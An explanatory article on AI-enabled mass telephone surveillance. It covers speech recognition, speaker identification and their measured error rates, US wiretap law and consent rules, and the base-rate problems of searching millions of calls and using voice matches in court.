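# AI-enabled mass voice surveillance and the limits of wiretap law

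## How software listens to a telephone call, and what wiretap law forbids

AI-enabled voice surveillance is the use of software to transcribe telephone calls, search the text and recognise the speakers, with no person listening to most of the calls. Wiretapping is nearly as old as the telephone, but for most of its history a tap was of little use until somebody listened to it, and few people were available to do that. Speech software now does much of this work cheaply, so an agency or a company can process every call on a line or a whole network, rather than the few it once had to choose.

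The legal rules are older than the software. The main one in the United States is the Wiretap Act of 1968, which sets out when the police may tap a line and makes most other tapping a crime. Congress wrote it just after two Supreme Court decisions, one about a hidden recorder in a lawyer's office and the other about a microphone on a telephone booth. Whether such rules still restrain governments, telephone companies and software suppliers depends partly on how the software works and what the Act forbids.

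### One call, step by step

A traditional telephone line carries each voice as 8,000 measurements of the sound wave per second, so a four-minute call produces 1.92 million numbers for each side. Audio capture means copying that stream, whether at the telephone exchange, on an internet calling company's server or on one of the handsets. The line cuts off the higher frequencies, which carry much of the difference between an "s" and an "f", so every later step of the analysis starts from poorer audio than a studio microphone would give. Newer mobile and internet services carry a wider range of frequencies.

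The software next splits the recording by speaker, without necessarily naming anyone, in a step called diarization. It removes silence, cuts the speech into pieces of a second or two and groups the pieces that sound alike. The result is a timetable (speaker A from 0 to 6 seconds, speaker B from 6 to 9). If the recorder kept the two sides of the call on separate channels, there is little left to do, unless the brother switches to loudspeaker and his wife joins in. If it mixed them, similar voices and overlapping speech cause mistakes.

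Speech recognition, also called transcription, turns speech into text. A neural network, a program that has learned its task from many examples, takes in the sound in slices of around a hundredth of a second and computes a likely sequence of words. It uses common word patterns in the language as well as the sounds, so a wrong transcript often still reads naturally.

The usual measure of quality is the word error rate. A tester compares the software's transcript with a careful human one, counts the wrong words (S), the missing words (D) and the added words (I), and divides by the number of words that the people actually spoke (N):

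word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose the woman said "meet me at the north gate at nine" and the transcript reads "meet me at north gate at five tonight". One word is missing, one is wrong and one is extra, so the word error rate is 3/8, or 37.5%. The rate can exceed 100% because there is no limit on the number of added words. It also weights all words equally, so dropping "the" counts as much as changing "nine" to "five", though only the second error would send a surveillance team to the gate at the wrong time.

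A separate neural network helps identify who is speaking. It converts each speaker's part of the audio into a speaker embedding, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers. Developers train the network to produce similar lists for samples of the same voice. A stored embedding, or a similar template, is called a voiceprint. To compare a new voice with a stored one, the software scores how close the two lists are, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as a match.

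Speaker verification checks whether a voice sample matches one claimed person, as when a bank confirms that a caller is the account holder. An agency looking for a fugitive who is using an unknown number needs speaker identification, which searches a set of enrolled voices for the one that matches the sample.

Either task can fail by accepting the wrong person or by rejecting the right one. If a tester runs 1,000 comparisons between different people and the software accepts 20 of them, the false-alarm rate is 2%. If it rejects 50 of 1,000 comparisons between recordings of the same person, the miss rate is 5%. Neither number means much alone, because a stricter threshold lowers the first and raises the second. Testers therefore often quote the equal error rate, which is the value of both rates at the threshold where they match. It is useful for ranking systems, but operators can choose a different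 threshold. An agency searching for one man might tolerate many false alarms, but a prosecutor should not. Both rates also vary considerably with the line, the language and the length of the sample.

In the last step, software analyzes the transcripts in bulk. Keyword search flags the calls that contain a particular name, place or slang word for a drug. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write a three-line summary of each call, or pick out from thousands of transcripts the callers who talked about moving money.

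Errors in one step carry into the next. If the transcript has "five" for "nine", the summary probably will too, and an analyst reading it may not be able to tell that the word was doubtful. If diarization attributes a man's incriminating sentence to his sister, the transcript will implicate her even if every word is correct. Catching these errors requires a person to listen to the audio, which takes the time that the buyer hoped the software would save.

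### What the process yields, and to whom

A call processed this way can leave behind a recording, a transcript and the speaker's identity, and each exposes different things. Somebody has to play a recording, more or less in real time, to learn what is in it. An analyst can skim a transcript in seconds, or search it years later along with a million others. Software can identify a speaker without relying on the words, even from a stretch of speech in a language that nobody in the agency understands, and the identity links the speaker to calls on other numbers.

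The legal rules also depend on who is listening. The state listens through the police, who in the United States generally need a judge's order, and through intelligence agencies, which mostly work under other statutes. An operator is a company that carries calls, such as a mobile network, an internet telephone service or a prison telephone company. A vendor supplies the speech software but does not carry the call. Congress wrote the Act in 1968 with police and telephone companies in mind. Vendors that process other firms' calls in real time came much later, and the Act has no rule written for them, so they must rely on someone's consent or be treated as an operator's agent.

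### Berger, Katz and the Act of 1968

For decades the U.S. Constitution gave callers almost no protection from wiretapping. The Fourth Amendment bars unreasonable searches and seizures, but in *Olmstead v. United States* (1928) the Supreme Court held that tapping a line without entering the house was not a search. Congress outlawed intercepting and divulging calls in 1934, but many states still let their own police tap lines with official permission.

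*Berger v. New York* (1967) began with a bar owner who complained that state liquor agents had raided him because he would not pay a bribe. Prosecutors sent him, carrying a hidden recorder, to meet an official, who quoted $10,000 for a licence and suggested a lawyer. On that evidence, a judge allowed a recording device in the lawyer's office for 60 days. Leads from those recordings resulted in a second 60-day order for another man's office, where two weeks of recording exposed a conspiracy in which Berger was the go-between. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed his conviction and held New York's eavesdropping statute unconstitutional. It ruled that the Fourth Amendment covers conversation and that capturing it with a device is a search. It also found that the statute in effect legalised general warrants, the open-ended search orders that British customs officers had used in the colonies.

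The U.S. Supreme Court decided *Katz v. United States* in December of the same year (1967). FBI agents had fixed a recorder to the outside of a telephone booth in Los Angeles from which Katz was passing betting information to Miami and Boston. They recorded only while he was using the booth and took care to overhear only him. The Court accepted that a judge could have authorised this recording, but it still reversed the conviction because the restraint "was imposed by the agents themselves, not by a judicial officer". It also dropped the old requirement that a search involve physical entry, reasoning that the Fourth Amendment "protects people, not places" and that a caller who shuts the door of a booth is shutting out "the uninvited ear". The point about restraint matters for any agency that holds a large store of American calls and promises to search it only for good reasons, because the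 agents in *Katz* also relied on limits they had set themselves.

Congress passed the Wiretap Act the next year. Its warrant rules, now in the U.S. Code's *Procedure for interception of wire, oral, or electronic communications*, correspond almost one for one to the faults the Court had found in New York's law.

| Fault in New York's law | Rule in the Wiretap Act |
|---|---|
| No belief in any particular offence | Probable cause that someone is committing, has committed or is about to commit an offence on a statutory list |
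| No description of the conversations sought | An order that describes the type of communication and the offence |
| Two months of listening on one showing of cause | Thirty days at most |
| Renewal merely "in the public interest" | A new application and new findings for each extension |
| No stop once officers had what they came for | An end as soon as officers reach the objective |
| No notice, and no report back to the court | Recordings under the judge's seal, and notice to the people named, normally within 90 days of the end |

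Officers must also show that ordinary methods have failed, or would probably fail or be too dangerous. Every order must require them to minimise the interception of communications that the Act does not let them intercept. Speech software disrupts this duty, known as minimisation, more than the others.

### An Act for human listeners

In 1968, minimisation meant that an agent wearing headphones stopped listening after realising that a call was about something irrelevant, such as groceries. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Scott v. United States* (1978) showed how little agents might do this in practice. In 1970, federal agents investigating a suspected drug conspiracy had tapped a Washington telephone for a month and intercepted virtually every call, though only 40 percent of the calls concerned narcotics. The agent in charge testified that the only time they stopped listening to a conversation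 was when they discovered that the tap was on the wrong line.

The appeals court let the evidence stand in *United States v. Scott* (1975). It reasoned that if agents had to decide afresh in each conversation whether to keep listening, criminals would simply open every call with small talk. The feasible method, it said, was to develop categories of probably innocent calls as the tap went on. Seven Supreme Court justices agreed with the result. They considered whether the interceptions were objectively reasonable, whatever the agents had intended, and found many of the calls so short or ambiguous that "even a seasoned listener would have been hard pressed" to judge them before they ended. Justice Brennan, dissenting with Justice Marshall, objected that the majority had relied on an after-the-fact reconstruction to excuse agents from a duty they had not tried to perform.

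The majority judged minimisation by what a person could tell during a call. Software could make minimisation stricter by sorting live calls faster than any agent and dropping the irrelevant ones. It could also make minimisation pointless, since an agency that can search everything afterwards has every reason to keep everything. *Scott* does not settle which of these the law would require. A defendant might argue that ignoring an available filter is unreasonable, and the government might answer that the filter is too unreliable to trust with evidence.

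A provision that Congress added in 1986 raises the same difficulty. When a call is in a foreign language or in code, and no expert is "reasonably available", officers may record first and minimise later. Congress presumably had in mind cases where no human translator was available. The wording does not settle whether a translation program counts as an expert. If it does, officers largely lose this justification for minimising later.

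Cost also helped limit wiretapping. Judges authorised 1,735 wiretaps in the year covered by the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*, down from 4,148 in 2015. The taps ran for 47 days on average. Among the 804 authorisations with cost data, installation and monitoring cost an average of $92,963, or roughly $2,000 a day if the two averages describe similar taps. The office does not separate wages from equipment, so the figure does not show whether listening is the main expense. The count covers only court-ordered criminal wiretaps. It excludes surveillance under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, and no report is required for an order to which one of the main parties to the communication has consented, according to the U.S. Courts' news release *2025 Wiretap Report* (2026).

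In a concurrence joined by three other justices in the U.S. Supreme Court's *US v. Jones* (2012), Justice Alito wrote that before computers, "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical", because long surveillance was costly and therefore rare. The case was about a GPS tracker on a car, and Alito cited wiretapping as the field where Congress had acted promptly. His observation still applies reasonably well to telephone calls, because Congress acted while listening was still expensive.

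Only some of the limits on surveillance depended on scarce labour. The recorders in *Berger* could run 24 hours a day with nobody in the room, and the justices objected to that. The probable cause requirement does not weaken when listening gets cheaper, and no police force can get an order for a whole city under the Act, however good its software is. Minimisation did depend on scarce labour, and so did the limits on listening that never needed a warrant. Nobody has to persuade a judge to allow that kind of listening, and cost was often the main limit on it.

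### The elements of the offence

Companies do much of that warrantless listening, and the part of the Act that matters to them is the crime it creates. The U.S. Code's *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited* (2023) sets out the offence, and the Code's *Definitions* defines its terms. A person may not intentionally acquire the contents of someone else's call with a device, unless a participant consents or another exception applies. It is also an offence to try to do so, to get somebody else to do so, or to disclose or use what one knows, or has reason to know, came from an illegal tap. The maximum prison term is five years. The Congressional Research Service's *Privacy*, an overview of the legislation, puts the fines at up to $250,000, or $500,000 for an organisation, and victims can sue for damages.

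Intent is the simplest element. Congress replaced "willfully" with "intentionally" in 1986, and a technician who accidentally overhears a call on a crossed line commits no crime.

Software matters most to the question of what counts as acquisition. The Act of 1968 covered only "aural" acquisition, which implies hearing. In 1986 Congress changed this to "aural or other acquisition", so the wording can cover a program that produces a transcript of a call no human ever hears. The U.S. Department of Justice's archived manual entry *Definition—"Intercept"* gives the view of its criminal lawyers, who follow a number of courts, that interception must happen at the same time as the call. On that reading, software that transcribes a live call may be intercepting it, while the same software transcribing a lawful recording the next morning is not. If the original recording was illegal, using its contents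 is still a crime.

A device is anything "which can be used to intercept" a communication, a definition that seems broad enough to include a server running speech software. Another entry in the same manual, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Definition—"Electronic, Mechanical, or Other Device"*, extends the definition to parts that someone could readily assemble into a device. The definition excludes hearing aids, as well as equipment that a communications provider uses in the ordinary course of its business.

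Federal wiretap law defines "contents" as "any information concerning the substance, purport, or meaning" of the communication. Transcripts and summaries plainly qualify. A voiceprint is a harder case because Congress removed the identity of the parties from the definition in 1986.

An operator's staff and agents may also intercept calls when this is a necessary part of providing the service or protecting the operator's property. But Congress barred companies that offer telephone service to the public from using "service observing or random monitoring" except for mechanical or quality checks. The rule was obviously aimed at supervisors listening in on customers' conversations. Software that analyses every call is hardly random, but a court would have to decide whether it is "service observing".

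### Whose consent

The exception that matters most for ordinary business calls is consent. Congress declared in 1968 that it wanted courts to control interception "where none of the parties to the communication has consented", and the federal rule, known as one-party consent, follows from that. Interception is not an offence if one participant agrees to it in advance or does the recording. An informant can therefore record a suspect for the police. Private people can also record their own calls, but they lose this protection if their purpose is to commit a crime or a tort (a civil wrong such as fraud or invasion of privacy).

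Some states, including California, Florida and Pennsylvania, require all-party consent, meaning that every participant must agree, at least for confidential or private conversations. In those states, a bank that wants outside software to analyse its customer calls needs the customer's consent as well as its own. Federal law normally requires only the bank's consent, and because the bank is a party to every call it receives, a single decision at head office can cover millions of conversations.

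In the European Union, the ePrivacy Directive of 2002 requires member states to prohibit anyone other than the users from listening to, tapping or storing communications without the consent of the users concerned, unless a law authorises it. Without such a law, therefore, everyone on the call must consent to the interception.

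## Testing speaker identification: the NIST evaluations and the problem of scale

Unlike a police wiretap, which starts with a suspect and a telephone line, a voice search starts with a sample of somebody's voice and looks for that voice in other people's calls. Anyone it picks out by mistake may therefore have no connection with the case. Much of the public evidence on how often that happens comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, which has tested speaker-recognition software since 1996. Eleven teams from 26 sites entered its latest round, SRE24, held in 2024, according to Greenberg, Diduch and colleagues (2025), in *The 2024 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation*. Singer, Greenberg and colleagues (2026) examined the results further in *Analysis of the NIST 2024 Speaker Recognition Evaluation*.

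### Trials, thresholds and costs

A NIST evaluation consists of a very large number of speaker-verification trials. In each trial, the software receives a sample of a known person's voice, called the enrolment, and a second recording that may or may not include that person. Searching stored calls for one person means running such a trial on every call, so the same error rates apply, but the errors have quite different consequences.

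In its plan for the 2024 round, NIST (2024) set the enrolment at roughly 10, 30 or 60 seconds of speech, or three samples of those lengths, and the test recording at 5 to 60 seconds. The speech came from outside North America, in Tunisian Arabic, French and English. The volunteers telephoned friends and relatives and filmed themselves talking, so some trials compared two calls and others compared a call with the sound from a video. Some trials also compared recordings in different languages. NIST left out comparisons between a man and a woman, presumably because they are too easy. The teams ran the software on their own machines and sent in the scores, and the rules forbade them to listen to the test recordings.

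The score for each trial is a likelihood ratio (strictly, its logarithm). It states how many times more probable the recording would be if the enrolled person were speaking than if somebody else were. NIST applies a threshold that it has fixed in advance, counts the misses and false alarms, and combines them into a cost. When both kinds of error are equally bad, the formula is:

cost = miss rate + β × false-alarm rate, where β = (1 − p) / p

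Here p is the assumed share of recordings in which the enrolled person is speaking. With p at 1 in 100, there are 99 chances of a false alarm for every chance of a miss, so β is 99. NIST also used 1 in 200, which makes β 199, and averaged the two costs. Software that rejected every recording would miss the enrolled person every time but raise no false alarms, for a cost of 1, so a system that scores above 1 is worse than having no system. Software with 5% misses and 0.1% false alarms at both thresholds would have costs of 0.149 and 0.249, or about 0.2 on average.

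β is also the threshold. At odds of 1 in 100, NIST counts a trial as a match if the software's likelihood ratio is above 99. A program can rank the trials in nearly perfect order and still do badly, if the ratios it gives are all ten times too high. Engineers call the agreement between the stated ratio and the real strength of the evidence calibration. The equal error rate ignores it, because it does not depend on a threshold fixed in advance.

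### The 2024 results

NIST lets teams publish their own results, but a team may not compare itself with other named teams without their consent, and NIST omits team names from its summaries. The public results for named teams therefore come from teams that chose to publish them.

*The JHU-MIT System for NIST SRE24*, by Villalba, Borgstrom and colleagues, reports that a joint team from Johns Hopkins University and MIT Lincoln Laboratory had an equal error rate of 3.60% and a cost of 0.366 with five systems combined and a free choice of training data. When the team could train only on recordings that NIST had specified, the figures rose to 5.96% and 0.574. *Analysis of the ABC classification backends for NIST SRE24*, by Cumani, Silnova and colleagues (2025), reports equal error rates of about 4.5% and 6.7% for ABC, a mainly European team, under the same two training conditions.

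Villalba and colleagues' extra data included speech from online video and calls by about 400 Tunisian Arabic speakers from earlier NIST rounds. An agency with plenty of recordings in its target's dialect might hope for the better figure, but one searching calls in a language for which it has little data should probably expect something closer to the worse one.

Greenberg and colleagues found that longer enrolment samples helped less than expected overall, and that some systems did better with three 10-second samples than with three 60-second ones. This matters for surveillance because half a minute of somebody's speech is easy to get. A voicemail greeting and a couple of short clips might be enough to enrol a person who has never had contact with the police.

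### Celebrities on video

Researchers report much lower error rates than these, mostly on VoxCeleb, a collection of more than 100,000 clips from YouTube videos of 1,251 celebrities (*Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs*, 2026). On its standard test, the equal error rate fell from 8.8% to 0.8% as neural networks replaced older statistical models. A more recent system has reached 0.14%, which Shangguan, Xu and Wang cite in *OpenSVBench* (2026) as a reason to look for harder tests.

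Barahona, Silnova and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of ABC Frontend Audio Systems for the NIST-SRE24*, started with a published network that had an equal error rate of 0.76% on the standard VoxCeleb test. After further training on telephone calls, its equal error rate on SRE24 was 8.06%, more than ten times as high. Poorer telephone audio, unfamiliar languages and comparisons between calls and videos each explain some of the gap, but the two rates do not show how much each contributes.

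A good rank on VoxCeleb also doesn't guarantee a good rank on telephone speech. A network design called ReDimNet had led the field on VoxCeleb's celebrity clips. Using the training data NIST specified, Barahona and colleagues measured its error rate on SRE24 at 14.3%, compared with 10.2% for the best of the older ResNet designs. A buyer who sees "under 1% error" in a brochure should ask which recordings the seller used.

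NIST deliberately mixed the conditions in SRE24 to make the task hard. An agency that enrols a speaker from one call and looks for him on the same line has an easier job, so a buyer needs a test on calls like the ones it will process.

### What raises the error rate

A change of channel between recordings reduced the accuracy of the Johns Hopkins and MIT system most. With calibration corrected after the evaluation, its equal error rate was 2.98% when both recordings were calls or both were videos, and 3.77% when one was a call and the other a video. The detection cost, a weighted measure of misses and false alarms, rose by 46%. Searching telephone calls for a suspect whose voice sample came from a speech on social media involves this mismatch. A change of language raised the equal error rate less, from 3.16% to 3.59%.

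Developers seem able to largely overcome language differences through training. The TidyVoice 2026 Challenge (2026) tested systems on speakers who switched languages. The collection it used covers about 40 languages, according to the *TidyVoice 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2026). The organisers' baseline system had an equal error rate of 9.06% on the main test. The best of 42 teams reduced this to 1.39%, but the weakest had 21.44%, so the spread between competing products may matter more than the state of the art.

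OpenSVBench covers a wider range of difficulties. Shangguan and colleagues ran 18 published systems on more than nine million trials, which they sorted into 11 kinds of condition. The best system averaged 9.96%. They used the networks as their developers had released them, without the calibration and tuning that a serious buyer would add, so the figures show what happens to software outside the conditions it was built for and are not a lower limit on error. Short samples and overlapping speech, both common on the telephone, gave these averages across the 18 systems:

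| Recordings | Easier condition | Equal error rate | Harder condition | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VoxCeleb clips | 3 seconds | 4.7% | Half a second | 31.2% |
| Chinese celebrity clips | 3 seconds | 15.6% | Half a second | 36.1% |
| Meetings (AliMeeting) | Light overlap | 4.8% | Heavy overlap | 17.6% |
| Conversations at home (CHiME-6) | Light overlap | 14.8% | Heavy overlap | 30.0% |

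Somebody who says only "yes" and "tomorrow" is hard to identify, and somebody on a loudspeaker call in a busy kitchen may be almost as hard. The effect of noise depended heavily on the training data. Two networks with the same basic design but different training data had equal error rates of 6.5% and 23.5% on noisy, echoing recordings. Accent and dialect were harder still, and even the strongest systems had equal error rates of 20 to 22%.

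Voices also change with age. *VoxKnesset* (Marmor, Zulti and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of 393 members of the Israeli parliament and found that the best model's equal error rate rose from 2.15% to 4.58% over 15 years. Some of that increase may come from the parliament's microphones, which probably changed too.

The equal error rate understates how much ageing affects a voiceprint in a database, because it is calculated with a new threshold for each time gap, while a working system normally keeps the same one. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Voiceprints to User Entities*, enrolled speakers from one utterance each and fixed the threshold so that about 2% of other people's samples would pass. Within a day of enrolment, the software rejected 29.8% of the right person's samples. After about a year it rejected 55.6%, although the equal error rate had risen only from 9.7% to 14.0%.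 This was an older network with very little enrolment speech. A newer one did much better, but its rejection rate still more than doubled over time, from 5.19% to 12.96%. False acceptances fell slightly, so an agency with ageing voiceprints would miss more of the people it was looking for without a rise in false alerts to warn it.

Emotion also seems to matter, though the evidence is weaker. *InterBias-SV* (Kamel, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) reports an average equal error rate of 8.3% when both samples were in a neutral voice and 25.6% when the second was fearful. The 25.6% figure should not be relied on, because five of the 12 models were not trained specifically to tell speakers apart, the emotions were acted, and the researchers could not confirm that the sets of trials were properly comparable. It is still plausible that fear raises error rates, which would matter because investigators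 might want to identify frightened callers.

Neither NIST's plan for SRE24 nor OpenSVBench has a separate category for illness or family resemblance, which are obvious gaps. Kamel and colleagues did include disordered speech, but they took their reference speakers from a different collection, so the effect of the disorder cannot be separated from differences between the collections. A bad cold would probably cause misses, and two brothers who share a telephone would probably cause false alarms, but a published error rate for unrelated, healthy volunteers does not establish how often either would happen.

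### Who bears the errors

An average can also hide differences between groups. The Johns Hopkins and MIT system, after its team's corrections, had nearly the same equal error rate on SRE24 for men (3.31%) and women (3.44%). But the detection cost was slightly higher for men because their scores were less well calibrated. A real system applies the same threshold to everyone, while each group's equal error rate is calculated at its own threshold, so comparing these rates can miss a difference that people would experience.

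In *VoxAging* (2025), ageing widened the gap between the sexes. Ten years after enrolment, the error rate was 6.77% for women and 4.09% for men. Performance worsened most among people between 40 and 50, and only slightly among those over 60. These results come from one network and one set of recordings, and it should not be assumed that women always fare worse, since error rates for men and women were nearly equal on SRE24.

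Dialect is the bigger worry, given the OpenSVBench figures. If a watch list consists mostly of men from one region, other men from that region will probably set off more than their share of the false alarms, because they already resemble the enrolled speakers in sex and accent. An overall false-alarm rate doesn't show this concentration, because it averages the errors over the whole country.

Speaker recognition software handles some people's voices badly. *Exploring individual speaker characteristics within a forensic automatic speaker recognition system* (2024) found that including vowels in the samples improved results in general but made almost no difference for some speakers. The study raises the possibility of a quality check that would flag problem speakers before anyone runs a comparison.

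### Cloned and disguised voices

The false-alarm rate measures how often a system wrongly matches people who happen to sound like the target. It doesn't cover people who deliberately imitate the target with voice-cloning software. ASVspoof, a long-running series of research challenges, separately tests software for distinguishing cloned or replayed speech from genuine speech. These detectors have their own misses and false alarms, which add to those of the speaker comparison.

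The telephone makes detection harder to study because it strips and compresses the signal that contains the traces of cloning. The proceedings of Odyssey 2026, a specialist workshop listed in the ISCA Archive (2026), include one paper on detecting fake audio over degraded channels and another on how telephone transmission affects attempts to trace a fake to the program that made it.

People can also use software to disguise their voices. *The VoicePrivacy 2026 challenge evaluation plan* (Miao, Tomashenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition for programs that conceal a speaker's identity while keeping the words and the emotion. The competition tests these programs against an attacker trained on disguised speech. Such tools have ordinary uses, such as sharing medical recordings. With them, a careful target may be harder to find than a volunteer in a NIST test, while people with no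 reason to hide remain as easy to match as before.

### Ten million calls

Suppose an agency has 10 million recorded calls and is looking for one person, who speaks on 100 of them. Its software misses 5% of the target's calls and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of everyone else's. It will find 95 of the 100 calls. It will also flag 0.1% of the other 9,999,900, which is about 10,000. The share of alerts that are correct is:

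95 / (95 + 10,000) = 0.94%

When only one in 100,000 callers is a target, software that makes the right decision on 99.9% of all calls still points to the wrong person in more than 99 of every 100 alerts. This happens because the base rate, the proportion of callers who are targets, is so low. The same software can be excellent for checking one caller at a bank.

These assumptions are generous to the software. They correspond to a detection cost of about 0.2 under NIST's formula, while the Johns Hopkins and MIT team's submission had a cost of 0.366. At a single threshold with a 0.1% false-alarm rate, a system with that higher cost would miss about 22% of the target's calls instead of 5%. It would produce 78 correct alerts instead of 95, along with the same 10,000 false ones, so the share of correct alerts would barely change. At the threshold where the miss and false-alarm rates are both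 3.6%, there would be about 360,000 false alerts, and about one alert in 3,700 would be correct.

However, the estimate of 10,000 false alerts may be too high, because NIST compares only people of the same sex. In a general population, about half of the other callers are of the opposite sex. If software almost never confuses a man with a woman, a 0.1% false-alarm rate on NIST's trials becomes about 0.05% on all calls. That would halve the false alerts to 5,000 and raise the share of alerts that are correct to just under 2%.

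A stricter threshold helps more. To make half of the alerts correct with 95 hits, the agency needs a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000, and the stricter threshold will make it miss some of those hits. The agency will also have trouble checking whether it has reached that rate. The development data for SRE24 contained 1.17 million audio trials from only 20 people. With equal numbers of men and women, there are 90 same-sex pairs, and a single pair with similar voices could produce most of the false alarms. Adding more recordings of the same people would not show how often strangers in a country of millions sound alike.

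False matches become more likely when the agency looks for many people at once. A single large prison could supply 1,000 enrolled voices. If the agency compares each call with all of them, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per comparison and with independent errors, a speaker who is not on the list has about a 37% chance (0.999^1,000) of matching nobody and about a 63% chance of at least one false match. Across 10 million calls, about 6.3 million would be matched to the wrong person. To bring the chance per call back to 0.1%, the agency would need a false-alarm rate of about one in a million per comparison.

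The errors are not really independent. If a caller's voice is close to one enrolled man's, it may well be close to his cousin's too, and an unusual voice may match nobody. The 63% figure is then too high because the false matches are concentrated on fewer callers, though the average is still one per call. The software will also tend to make the same mistake each time those people make a call.

### The case for searching anyway

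An intelligence officer could accept this arithmetic and still want the software, because it narrows the search. About one alert in 106 is the target's call, compared with one in 100,000 of all the calls searched. If an analyst needs a minute to listen to each alert, checking all 10,095 takes 168 hours, or roughly a month's work for one person, and the agency ends up with 95 calls it could never have found by hand. NIST's cost formula gives a miss and a false alarm equal weight, but an agency hunting a kidnapper considers a miss worse, because a false alarm takes only a minute of an analyst's time.

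In the minute it takes to check a false alert, an analyst listens to a stranger's private call. The 10,000 false alerts are 10,000 such intrusions, and they end there only if an analyst listens to the call. An agency short of staff may be tempted to let the alert stand, pass the name to another database, or have a program summarise the transcript, with whatever word errors it contains.

The better reply is that nobody needs to search all 10 million calls by voice. Agencies usually have metadata, the records of which number called which, when, and from where. Suppose the target is known to be in a certain town and to call a certain group of contacts, and that this leaves 10,000 calls, including all 100 of the target's. One candidate call in 100 is now the right one. The software still finds 95 of them, but it flags only about 10 of the other 9,900:

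95 / (95 + 10) = about 91%

The software has not improved. Metadata ruled out most of the calls, and the voice comparison identified the speaker from those that remained. This is a strong argument for using voice search late in an investigation, on a small set of calls, rather than running it on everything first. This sequence also resembles the older legal procedure, in which officers needed grounds for choosing a line before they listened to it.

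The 91% figure depends on two assumptions that may fail. The first is that the metadata is right. A target who has borrowed a telephone or moved to another town is excluded from the pool before the software compares any voices. The second is that the false-alarm rate stays at 0.1% in the smaller pool. It could be higher, because people who live in one town and call the same contacts are likely to share a dialect, and some will be related. If the rate is 1%, there will be 99 false alerts and 95 correct ones, so only 49% of alerts will be correct.

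### A voice match in court

A trial court has a smaller pool again, with one defendant and usually some other evidence. The same arithmetic applies, and the likelihood ratio is the way to do it:

odds after the match = odds before the match × likelihood ratio

In the example, the software flags 95% of the target's calls and 0.1% of other people's, so an alert has a likelihood ratio of 950. If the odds that a call was the target's were 1 to 99,999 before the alert, they are about 1 to 105 after it. If they were 1 to 99 before, they are nearly 10 to 1 after. A witness who testifies that the match is "99.9% certain" has confused the chance that an innocent person would match, which is a property of the software, with the chance that a person who matches is innocent, which depends on everything else in the case and is for the jury to weigh.

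An expert should therefore give the ratio without drawing a conclusion from it. The ratio then has to be right, so calibration matters much more than it does for producing leads. Villalba and colleagues' best single network had a detection cost of 0.395 on SRE24 when they calibrated it on data kept separate from the data used to adapt it. When they used the same data for both, the cost was 1.04, worse than rejecting every recording. The network ranked the trials almost equally well both times, but the second calibration misstated the strength of the evidence, which is the number an expert would give the court.

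The ratio also has to suit the recordings in the case. A figure from minute-long calls on a good line does not apply to four seconds of shouting, or to a voiceprint that is eight years old. A defence lawyer ought to ask for "case-specific validation", a phrase from the title of Daniel Ramos's talk at Odyssey 2026. This would be a test on known speakers with the same kind of telephone, language, sample length and time gap as in the case. In some cases nobody will have enough suitable recordings for such a test, and the honest course is then to give no number.

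American federal judges already have a reason to insist on this. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told them to consider, among other things, whether anyone had tested a scientific technique and what its known or potential error rate was. An error rate measured on VoxCeleb formally answers that question, but it should not satisfy a judge who has seen how the same network performed on telephone calls.

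The weight of a voice match also depends on how the police found the defendant. If they already suspected him and then compared his voice, the match is new evidence. If the software picked him out of 10 million calls, it was almost certain to find someone who sounded right, and the prosecution needs other evidence that he was the speaker. Metadata already used to calculate the 91% cannot be counted again as independent support. An alert that is correct less than 1% of the time could hardly amount to probable cause for a warrant on its own, though an officer who told the judge only that the software was "99.9% accurate" might make it seem sufficient.

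To contest a speaker identification, the defence needs the original audio, the enrolment sample, the match threshold and the number of voices the police searched. Its expert cannot test the identification using only a transcript with a name beside each line.

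## Testing transcription of telephone speech: errors and cost

The words beside the name can be wrong too. In one test a young Englishman said "I did look at that", and the software wrote "I didn't look at that". The same software turned "for long time" into "for a long time". The word error rate counts both mistakes equally:

"I didn't look at that": 1 wrong word / 5 spoken = 20%

"for a long time": 1 extra word / 3 spoken = 33%

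A harmless transcription error can get a worse score than one that changes the meaning. Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026) report an example of each in *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors*. They ran CrisperWhisper, a version of OpenAI's free speech recogniser Whisper, on five minutes of conversation from each of 13 young men from Bradford and Leicester. The men wore microphones in a quiet room, so the audio was much better than a telephone's, but errors still made up about 10% of the transcripts. Most were substitutions of one word or phrase for another, and 88.5% of those lost the original meaning. Around half of the substitutions were nonsense, which a reader can at least notice. But about a quarter, or roughly three a minute, made sense and sounded like what the man had said, but meant something else.

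### Error rates on real calls

Sellers usually quote lower error rates. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares 86 systems, and by March 2026 the best had an average word error rate of 5.42% on short English clips. The clips come from audiobooks, talks, podcasts, parliamentary speeches, meetings and company earnings calls, but not from private telephone conversations. The scoring ignores punctuation and fillers such as "um". On longer recordings, which include informal interviews, the best average was 7.32%. Developers can also tune their systems to a public test, or train on its recordings by accident. Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026) describes new test recordings, in several accents, that the company keeps private for this reason, but the default average still excludes them.

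To test transcription of ordinary calls, researchers still rely on two American collections from the 1990s, Switchboard and CallHome, which the US Department of Defense helped pay for. In *Beyond Fresh Starts*, Chattopadhyay, Erdmann and Ostendorf (2026) tested two systems that transcribe speech live, with a delay of about a sixth of a second. The better one, NVIDIA's Nemotron, had a word error rate of 10.9% on Switchboard and 13.8% on CallHome when it started afresh at each speaker's turn, as most commercial voice systems do. CallHome is the fairer test, because both systems had trained on other Switchboard calls. Software that transcribes stored recordings can also use the words that follow an unclear sound, so an agency willing to wait should get somewhat better results. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, paid for the study.

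The error rate was much higher for the first word of each turn, at about 32% on both collections. The software had no earlier words to use as context, and people tend to start quickly and indistinctly. When the software kept its memory of the last substantial turn, the rate fell to between 28% and 30%. These errors matter out of proportion to their number because the first word of a reply is often "yes" or "no".

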